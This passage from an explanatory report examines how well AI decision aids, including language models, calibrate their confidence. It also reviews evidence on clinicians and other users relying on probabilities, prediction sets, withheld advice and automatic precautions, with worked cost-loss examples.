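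The errors depended strongly on difficulty. The models were mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic problems. In one test, they predicted a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, then stated the chance that the prediction was close. When "close" meant within one year, the average stated chance was 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Stated confidence fell as the task got harder, but not nearly enough. An aid with this pattern would look fine on routine cases and be far too confident on difficult ones.

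Models designed to reason at length did much better on this test. Across all its versions, their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. The ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average chance of being right of 52.8%.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that almost nobody could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than honest guessing. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the study. A newer model is therefore not necessarily a better calibrated one.

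More recent models still differ widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had AI agents answer 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. Because its scores barely varied, they were almost no help in identifying which answers to doubt.

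Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it gave a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. When irrelevant documents were added, making the evidence harder to find, there was a small gap between its confidence (93.5%) and its accuracy (88.9%). Looking only at these most confident answers would hide a larger gap in the 46 answers across both conditions with a confidence of 80–89, which averaged about 86% confidence but were right only 65% of the time.

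The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller. Across the six models tested with the extra documents, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, but provisional regrading reduced that to about 50%. Sánchez argues that people who have to sign off on an answer need a link to the evidence for each claim rather than a confidence score, because they can check only the evidence.

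Models still have large calibration errors on very hard questions. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, early models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80 points. The top entry on the leaderboard is now right 54.8% of the time, with an error of 39 points. The next two are both right about 46% of the time, but their errors are 20 and 51 points. These figures give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so they aren't comparable with expected calibration error. The test is also unusually harsh because its designers chose questions that earlier models got wrong.

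Small or weak models may be even more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that got only 16–29% of a set of hard questions right but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The worst failures came when the models' internal probabilities were spread across several answers, so the stated confidence hid uncertainty that the designers could have detected.

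Terranova and colleagues found a similar loss of information when they compared four ways of getting a confidence estimate from a model answering multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often it repeated the same answer, then phrases such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. This is awkward for designers because percentages are the easiest estimate to obtain and often the clearest for readers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* adds that people may trust a precise number too much even when calibration is good on average.

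Phrases that express confidence are as vague here as in weather forecasts, and speakers of different languages read them differently. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten people in each of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a model's wording suggested. An English reader's range was 23 points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers tended to read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than other groups did, while Japanese speakers tended to read the most certain ones as less confident. The models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages. For both reasons, a warning system tested only in English could mislead people who use it in another language.

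### Repairing the numbers

Designers can often correct an aid's confidence without rebuilding it. A common method, temperature scaling, adjusts all the scores with a single number, T, chosen to fit cases that the designers set aside for testing. For a yes-or-no question:

corrected odds = original odds^(1/T)

With T = 2, the correction takes the square root of the odds. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. That would bring scores as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol's much closer to actual accuracy. The correction wouldn't improve discrimination, because it leaves the scores in the same order.

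A single correction can also worsen calibration for rare dangers. The same T = 2 turns a 1% chance into 9%. If most scores were too extreme but the 1% was correct, this change would lead to many needless precautions. If an aid is underconfident on easy cases and overconfident on hard ones, no single value of T can fix both. Designers can fit separate corrections for different kinds of case, but each correction needs enough test cases of its own, and dangerous events are usually too rare to provide them.

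Another method, conformal prediction, replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Designers use past cases to make the set large enough to include the correct answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and in its basic form it is an average over all cases. If roads freeze on 5% of nights, an aid that shows "no freeze" every night is right 95% of the time, so it meets the 90% guarantee even though it misses every freeze. Designers can set a separate guarantee for freezing nights or have the aid withhold advice in unfamiliar conditions, but they need records of enough freezing nights to check that either remedy works.

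## What happens when clinicians use such aids?

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake. Clinicians know much more about their task and often have information that an aid lacks, such as a patient's history, so they should be better than most people at judging when an aid is wrong. Experiments with past or invented cases can test this closely, but only studies of real patients can show whether the aids improve patients' health.

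### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

In the most detailed experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. An AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays gave the probability that each of several conditions was present but did not recommend any action. For each condition, the radiologists gave their own probability and, unless they had ruled the condition out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

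Each radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the AI was and saw its output for 50 example patients. Most read each X-ray once, but 68 read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's probabilities, so the researchers could see how the probabilities changed their judgement.

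No test could establish every patient's diagnosis, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also took 4% longer. The clinical history was more useful and brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

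Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

Losing accuracy in the middle of the probability range is a problem for precautionary decisions. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a needless follow-up about half as bad as a missed condition. By the rule that Bench used for heart monitoring, follow-up is then worthwhile once the probability reaches 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A small shift in an estimate near that point can change whether the patient gets follow-up.

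### Why a middling probability did harm

A perfectly rational radiologist could not do worse on average by seeing the AI's probability, since she could always give it no weight. Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm by two errors, which they estimated by fitting a formula to the radiologists' answers:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its probability raises or lowers the usual odds of the condition. The power of 0.26 means radiologists gave this evidence much less weight than their own judgement. That error alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit.

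The radiologists' more damaging error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They and the AI look at the same X-ray, so they have already considered much of the evidence behind the AI's number.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40%, then the AI shows 20%. Because 20% is twice the usual rate, it looks like further evidence for the condition. The AI's figure raises the usual odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the formula predicts she will increase her estimate to 46%. But the AI may usually show more than 20% when a patient with such a shadow has the condition. In that case, 20% is evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate, perhaps to 30%.

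The researchers used their model to predict how a radiologist who made only this second error would respond to the AI in each assessment. They then grouped the assessments by predicted response and measured what had happened in each group.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of assessments | Actual change in distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
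| Right direction, but too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was close to zero, which counts against another explanation, that they revise only upwards because they fear being sued. Still, the first explanation comes from fitting a model to their answers. A direct test would be to teach some radiologists how the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs and see whether the harm disappears.

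Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results, since the radiologists were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally diagnosed the patients, and offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the AI was an academic model from 2019, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The experiment also had no group that saw a plain verdict such as "condition present", so it can't show whether radiologists do better or worse with a probability than with advice alone.

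The August 2026 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, first issued in 2023, reports that 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. It also cites two later analyses of who benefits. Yu and colleagues found in 2024 that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted how much they gained from using it. Martin found in 2026 that radiologists with a better idea of how accurate they were gained more. That fits the bird example, in which Anna benefits from the AI's confidence only if she knows how often she is right herself.

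### Adding uncertainty to a recommendation

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, came closer to testing advice paired with information about uncertainty. They gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnostic recommendations with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a lot.

Both amounts of information gave people a more accurate idea of what the AI could do and improved their mental workload. The larger amount did not make the AI seem more transparent. Jaki and colleagues conclude that moderate information best supports appropriate reliance by improving people's understanding and workload.

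This result is encouraging because the groups differed in the uncertainty information they saw. The explanation of why that information helped is less certain. It relies on a mediation analysis, which checks whether people who understood the AI better also used its advice better, but those people may simply have been better diagnosticians. The experiment also took place online, where a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody.

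Uncertainty information was less helpful in a small study of nurse scheduling, a precautionary decision in which a ward manager can pay for an extra nurse or risk being short-staffed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype with 16 people at a hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The prototype forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Participants used one version with plain forecasts, one with shaded bands showing the range of likely values, and one with the bands and a record of past forecasts.

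| | Plain forecast | With bands | With bands and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in decisions (out of 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Finding the days that needed action (score out of 1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the days with the least certain absence forecasts (score out of 1) | not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The bands significantly lowered people's confidence without changing how well they found the days that needed action. Many people also misread the bands, although they could click a button for an explanation that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

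Lower confidence can be appropriate, since a manager who takes an uncertain forecast as fact is too confident. But confidence should fall most on the days when the forecast is least certain, and people can't make that adjustment if they can't identify those days. The study is a weak test of whether the bands improve decisions, because the screen already marked the days that needed action. The version with the past record was also always shown last, so practice may explain its better scores.

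The same participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a rota, with and without a short reason for each. The reasons made almost no difference to how many suggestions they accepted (4.5 with reasons, 4.4 without) or to their confidence. But eye-tracking glasses showed that, when given reasons, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the rota. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the rota. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagrams of medical arguments also led people to check less, which is a concern if the advice is wrong.

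### A sepsis alert that can hold back

Studies of real patients have tested whole systems, and none of those described here isolates the effect of an uncertainty signal. COMPOSER, an AI at the University of California San Diego, comes closest to having such a signal. It alerts emergency nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it can withhold a prediction when the patient's data look unfamiliar or faulty. In an interview with Physician's Weekly, one of its developers compared this to a doctor who says "I'm not sure" and waits for more data.

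Aaron Boussina and colleagues compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments adopted the sepsis prediction model. Their study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, covered 6,217 adults with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, according to Physician's Weekly. That implies a fall from about 11% to about 9%. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 points, a relative increase of 10%, which implies a rise from about 50% to about 55%.

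These are large benefits if COMPOSER caused them, but a before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. The study period began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the patients, staffing and other treatments may have changed. An alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases of sepsis, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no one is saved.

The increase in patients getting the full treatment can't explain the whole drop in deaths. If COMPOSER worked only by getting the full treatment to 5 more patients in every 100, the treatment would have had to save 38% of those extra patients to avoid 1.9 deaths per 100, but only about 11% of sepsis patients were dying in the first place. Earlier treatment of the other patients may account for the rest, but so may changes unrelated to the alert.

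The study also doesn't show whether letting COMPOSER decline to predict helped, because it didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that always made a prediction. Declining could well help by reducing false alarms, but it also makes the absence of an alert harder to interpret. According to UC San Diego, COMPOSER sends no alert when another condition is a more likely explanation for the patient's risk pattern. If it also sends no alert when a patient is unfamiliar to the system, a nurse can't tell whether sepsis is unlikely or the system couldn't make a prediction. A nurse who relies on the absence of an alert could then overlook the patients the system is least able to assess.

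### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a tool that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The colours show clinicians how serious a possible mistake is, but not how likely the AI is to be right.

The tool's first large study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. According to OpenAI, a partner in the study, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimates that at Penda alone, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. It adds that these results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. iAfrica reported that two patients died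 during the study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

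Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw result because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. In absolute terms, the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

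The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Reviewers did rate the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate with the AI. Better decisions may not measurably improve outcomes within two weeks, since treatment failed for few patients in either group. Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from colleagues who had the tool.

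The trial's most useful evidence about compliance comes from 1,000 red alerts that physicians reviewed. The reviewers rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Yet clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. In 72% of cases, the reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. That may overstate the problem, because reviewers who had just approved the advice were likely to fault clinicians who departed from it. Still, the review points to much more disuse than automation bias.

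Every clinician with the tool saw the colours, so the trial can't show what effect they had. It also can't show whether a confidence estimate would have helped. Because 92% of the advice was sound, an accurate label would have read "probably right" on almost every red alert. That might have persuaded more clinicians to act, but it would have protected patients from the 4% of advice that was unsafe only if the AI's confidence had been lower in those cases.

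### When the aid is much better than its user

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several simulated AI doctors debate a case and choose tests before settling on an answer. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated versions of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the AI diagnosed 83% correctly. The physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a set of emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

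Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) summarised them, saying the tool was more than twice as accurate as the physicians. The physicians in the study were generalists, an objection that Park attributes to TechCrunch. The gap would probably be smaller in a hospital, where specialists or teams usually handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study also did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

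The study compared the AI with physicians, so it does not show how well a physician would do with the AI's help. But the figures show how a large gap in accuracy changes the meaning of a disagreement. Let a be the aid's accuracy and h the user's, and suppose that they make their errors independently. Among the cases where only one of them is right, the share in which it is the aid is:

a × (1 − h) / [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

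If the AI and the physician are each right 60% of the time, the AI is right in 50% of the disagreements where one of them is right, so a disagreement gives the physician no reason to prefer either answer. With the figures for the very difficult cases (83% for the AI and 36% for physicians), that share is 90%. A physician who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would then replace about nine right answers for every wrong one she corrected. If both tend to err on the same cases, which is likely, the ratio would be even worse.

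A low confidence score does not necessarily justify overruling the AI, because the physician may be even less accurate than the AI in those cases. The score can still be a useful reason to order another test or call a specialist.

It is also harder to check an aid that is better than its user. A physician who could not have solved a case may be unable to recognise a plausible wrong answer to it. And the rarer the aid's errors are, the more of her rejections will be mistakes. Suppose that she corrects a share c of the aid's wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share f of its right ones. Her checking improves accuracy only if:

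c × (1 − a) > f × a

If a clinician corrects half of an aid's wrong answers and rejects 5% of its right ones, she fixes about 8 errors and introduces about 4 in 100 cases when the aid is 83% accurate. When the aid is 95% accurate, she fixes between 2 and 3 errors and introduces almost 5. She breaks even when the aid is 91% accurate. An aid that rarely errs also gives her little practice in spotting mistakes, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long dependence on AI could erode clinicians' skills.

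As with alarms, rejecting advice does less harm when the advice is not to act. If the 95%-accurate aid always advises against further tests, the physician's 5 mistaken rejections lead to needless tests, while her 2 or 3 correct ones catch disease the aid missed. Her checks are worthwhile if missing a disease is more than about twice as bad as a needless test.

A clinician who is less accurate than the aid can still be right to overrule it when she has information that it lacks. In the radiology experiment, radiologists' estimates improved when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have. A doctor has a good reason to depart from the advice if she learns that her patient stopped taking a medicine last week but the record still lists it as current. Disagreeing with the AI about the same X-ray is a much weaker reason when the AI usually reads X-rays more accurately than she does.

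## When is it safer to withhold advice, narrow the choices or act automatically?

A road manager who sees a 20% chance of freezing has to decide how much weight to give it, and people often do this badly. Designers can use the same estimate in ways that don't require her to weigh it. The aid can withhold advice when it is unsure, list the possibilities it can't rule out, limit her to a few sensible actions, or have the road salted automatically. All of these move part of the judgement from the manager to the designers, who have to get it right in advance.

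### Withholding advice

An aid that withholds advice needs a rule for when to withhold it. Suppose the manager can spend $200 in time and fuel to drive out at midnight and find out for certain whether the road will freeze. Salting costs $1,000. If the chance of freezing is p, leaving the road unsalted costs an average of $6,000 × p. Checking costs an average of $200 + $1,000 × p, because she then salts only if a freeze is coming.

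Checking is cheaper than leaving the road bare once p is above 4%, and cheaper than salting as long as p is below 80%. The aid should therefore refer the decision to her between those two figures and give advice outside them. If K is the cost of a check that is always right, C the cost of the precaution and L the loss it prevents, the rule is:

refer the case when K / (L − C) < p < 1 − K / C

If the check cost $800, the range would shrink to 16–20%, and above about $833 it would disappear. The range would also be narrower if the check were often wrong. An aid's low confidence therefore justifies withholding advice only if the person can do better without that advice, at a reasonable cost.

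Referring uncertain cases to a person can create a lot of work. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* describes an AI that looked for cancer in prostate biopsies and made 14 errors in 794 predictions. When it could flag predictions as unreliable, it flagged 175 (22%), and one error remained among the rest. At least 161 of the flagged predictions were correct. With unusual types of tissue, flagging cut the errors from 44 to 3, but the AI flagged 80% of the cases. These figures don't include any errors by the pathologists who would have to read the flagged biopsies.

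Designers often assume that when an aid refers a case to a person, that person will decide as they would have without the aid. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They handled the first three cases without the AI. In the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong scores and a few of its right ones.

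On the conditions that the researchers had marked for withholding, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's scores. Withholding the scores reversed part of this drop. But clinicians then failed more often to treat patients who needed treatment than when they had no AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

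The message was clear, because clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld score implied nothing about the patient. Perhaps the lack of a high score still reassured them. The experiment also tested withholding under the most favourable conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong scores, which can only be estimated when an aid is used in practice.

Results from a conservation task were more encouraging. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people became significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. However, accuracy counts missed dangers and false alarms equally, so it could improve even if people missed more dangers.

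### When silence looks like safety

A blank screen is riskier than a message. Suppose a road manager's aid shows nothing on 200 nights. On 180 of them, the screen is blank because the chance of freezing is only 1%. On the other 20, the sensor has failed and the true chance is 30%. The road freezes on only 3.9% of the 200 nights, so the manager learns to treat a blank screen as a sign of safety. But on the 20 nights with a faulty sensor, leaving the road bare costs an average of $1,800, compared with $1,000 for salting it, so she loses $16,000 in total by not salting. Nurses who use COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that can decline to make a prediction, could also mistake the lack of an alert for a sign of safety.

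People can also accept an explicit all-clear too readily. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the labels 51 people gave medical images, with an AI's help, with an independent radiologist standard. Whenever someone wrongly followed the AI on the 27 unambiguous images, it had missed a real abnormality and the person agreed that nothing was there. That kind of mistake matters most for precautions, though this result doesn't show that people prefer it.

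An aid should therefore distinguish "no danger" from "no estimate". If the precaution is cheap, a missing estimate can also be a reason to take it until someone checks. Salting on the 20 nights when the sensor was faulty would have cost $20,000, compared with an average of $36,000 for leaving the road unsalted.

### Listing what the aid can't rule out

When its estimate is uncertain, a decision aid can show several possibilities, called a prediction set, instead of withholding advice. Designers usually build these sets with conformal prediction. Suppose an AI estimates each evening how likely a road is to be dry, wet or icy the next morning, and its designers want the sets to include the true condition at least 80% of the time.

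1. The designers collect past mornings that the AI did not learn from. In this example there are nine.
2. They give each morning a score, which is 1 minus the probability the AI had assigned to what actually happened. If the AI gave a 60% chance of a wet road and the road was wet, the score is 0.40. A high score means that the AI did badly.
3. They sort the scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
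4. They choose a cut-off. For n past cases and a target of 1 − α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70.
5. For each new morning, the set includes every condition that would score 0.70 or less, which means every condition with a probability of at least 30%.

If the AI gives a 90% chance of a dry road, the set is just "dry". If it gives 45% for dry, 35% for wet and 20% for icy, the set is "dry or wet".

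The method works because, if the new morning resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the cut-off. The exact guarantee is:

P(the set contains the true condition) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over new cases and over the past cases the designers might have collected, not the chance that any particular set is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied papers sometimes mistake it for a personalised measure of uncertainty. The sets may cover some kinds of case much more often than others. With only nine past mornings, there is about a one in five chance that the designers' cut-off will cover fewer than 70% of future mornings. More past cases reduce this risk.

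For precautions, the main problem is that a set can achieve the promised 80% coverage and still omit the condition that calls for action. The manager who sees "dry or wet" will not salt, although a 20% chance of ice is above her 16.7% threshold.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes a natural way to act on a set, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the set includes ice, the worst outcome of leaving the road bare is a $6,000 penalty, so the manager salts. If it doesn't, she leaves the road bare and saves the cost of salting. In this example the set includes ice only when the estimated chance of ice is at least 30%, so she salts only on those nights. If the designers demanded much higher coverage, the set might include ice at 2%, and she would salt on many nights when she shouldn't. The choice of coverage therefore determines how cautious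 she is, and designers can get this badly wrong if they pick a round number such as 90% without considering her costs.

A set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely. Hullman and colleagues note that users must therefore find their own way to choose among them, whereas people who face different losses can all use a calibrated probability.

### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

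Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, asked 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, a list of possible answers that was longer when the AI was less certain. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

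People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. On the comments task, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists. They gained most when the set contained a single answer. Conformal sets were also shorter on average, so some of the benefit probably came from having fewer options to consider. On two of the tasks, the AI's top answer was still more accurate than people with conformal sets (67% compared with 59% for the comments). No group saw a single answer with a confidence score, which would have been the closest comparison with an aid that pairs advice with an uncertainty estimate.

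*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with the AI's top answer shown with a confidence score. In the study, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. On easy photographs, the sets were no better than the top answer, and sometimes worse. When easy photographs were distorted by effects such as blur or frost, people were right about 80% of the time with the sets and 90% with the top answer. The sets were more useful on hard photographs with the same distortions.

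| Accuracy on hard, distorted photographs | Where sets averaged 30 labels | Where sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer with confidence score | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers with confidence scores | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 45% | 51% |

When the sets were largest, people did just as well without AI, and Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases. On hard photographs without distortion, accuracy was also lower with larger sets (53%) than with smaller ones (74%), though the photographs with larger sets were probably harder.

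Unnecessary entries in a prediction set may also be a problem for specialists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones. A clinician who planned for the worst condition in such a set would order many needless tests.

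### Making people choose from a short list

Some designs don't let people choose anything outside the conformal set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted blurry images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI was right 85%. The strict version required people to choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them pick "Other" and give a different answer.

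The strict version led to better accuracy at every competitive setting. People who were free to leave the set did sometimes find a right answer that it lacked, but more often they got the answer wrong when the set contained it. Under the strict version, accuracy is:

share of sets with the right answer × accuracy when the set contains it

If a decision aid makes people choose from a set of options, 95% of sets contain the right answer and people find it in 92% of those, they are right 87% of the time. When the set omits the right answer, they will be wrong even if they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to keep this harm below a rate that the designers choose. Using people's answers from two studies, they found that reducing this harm also reduced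 accuracy.

The same idea can apply to a series of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a wildfire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chose one burning square to put out before the fire spread again. An AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares that scored within ε of the best one, with a little randomness added. The AI in effect made the choice at ε = 0, and the player could choose freely at ε = 1.

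Players did best when ε was about 0.1, outperforming players with a free choice by about 30% and the AI alone by 2.3%. They had no confidence score to interpret and did not have to decide when to trust the AI. The researchers picked the best setting from the same games they used to measure the gain, so the small lead over the AI may be slightly inflated.

This is one of the few designs in which people and an AI together did better than either alone, but it was tested in a single simple game. The researchers measured average results and recommend further work on safety before anyone uses the method where the stakes are high. An average could hide a few disasters in which the AI removed the only good choice. For decisions about precautions, an obvious safeguard is to always keep the cautious option available. The manager could then always choose to salt, though some of the salting would be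 needless.

### Asking for a judgement first, and fitting the help to the task

An aid can also prompt the user for her own judgement before it gives advice. This makes her think about the case and gives the aid information it can use. Corvelo Benz and colleagues showed that the best cut-off for an AI's estimate can depend on how confident the user already is, so an aid with data on her confidence could apply the right cut-off for her.

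It is still unclear whether people make better decisions when they are asked for their own answer before seeing advice. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved visual puzzles alone and did better once they saw an AI's answer. An explanation of that answer then made them more confident but no more accurate. Everyone answered first, so we can't tell from this experiment what difference that made.

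The same is true of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), in which 348 people received advice from one or more AIs. The experiment does suggest that disagreement between AIs could be another way to convey doubt without a number. When the AIs strongly agreed, people followed them too readily. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

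The best kind of help may depend on the task. In the second experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, 100 people solved harder visual puzzles, some of them with an AI that was right 60% of the time. They got 25% right alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. The third experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was also right 60% of the time.

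| Accuracy on the logic questions | |
|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 49% |
| With probabilities | 47% |
| With an expert's explanation | 56% |
| With the language model's explanation | 73% |

A written argument may help more with logic because the reader can check each step. But people given the language model's explanations still corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers. Each group had only 20 people, and the two tasks used different AI systems, so the results don't establish which kind of help suits which task.

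The researchers also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that automatically used the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. No group worked under this rule, but the result suggests that people sometimes lose accuracy by reviewing answers they should accept.

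### Taking the precaution automatically

Whether an aid should act by itself depends on what the person would do if it only gave advice. Suppose it has picked out nights with a chance p of freezing. An automatic salt truck costs C on each of them. If the manager decides instead, she salts on a share h of the nights that will freeze and a share f of the nights that won't. Automatic salting is cheaper on average when:

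p × (1 − h) × (L − C) > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × C

The left side is the net loss avoided on freezing nights when she would have left the road unsalted. The right side is the salt wasted on other nights when she would have been right to leave it unsalted.

If she can't tell the two kinds of night apart, h equals f, and the condition becomes p > C / L, the ordinary cost-loss rule. In that case, whenever the precaution is worth taking, letting her decide can only make things worse. Suppose p is 20% and she salts on 70% of nights of each kind. The left side is then $300 and the right side is $240, so automatic salting saves $60 a night.

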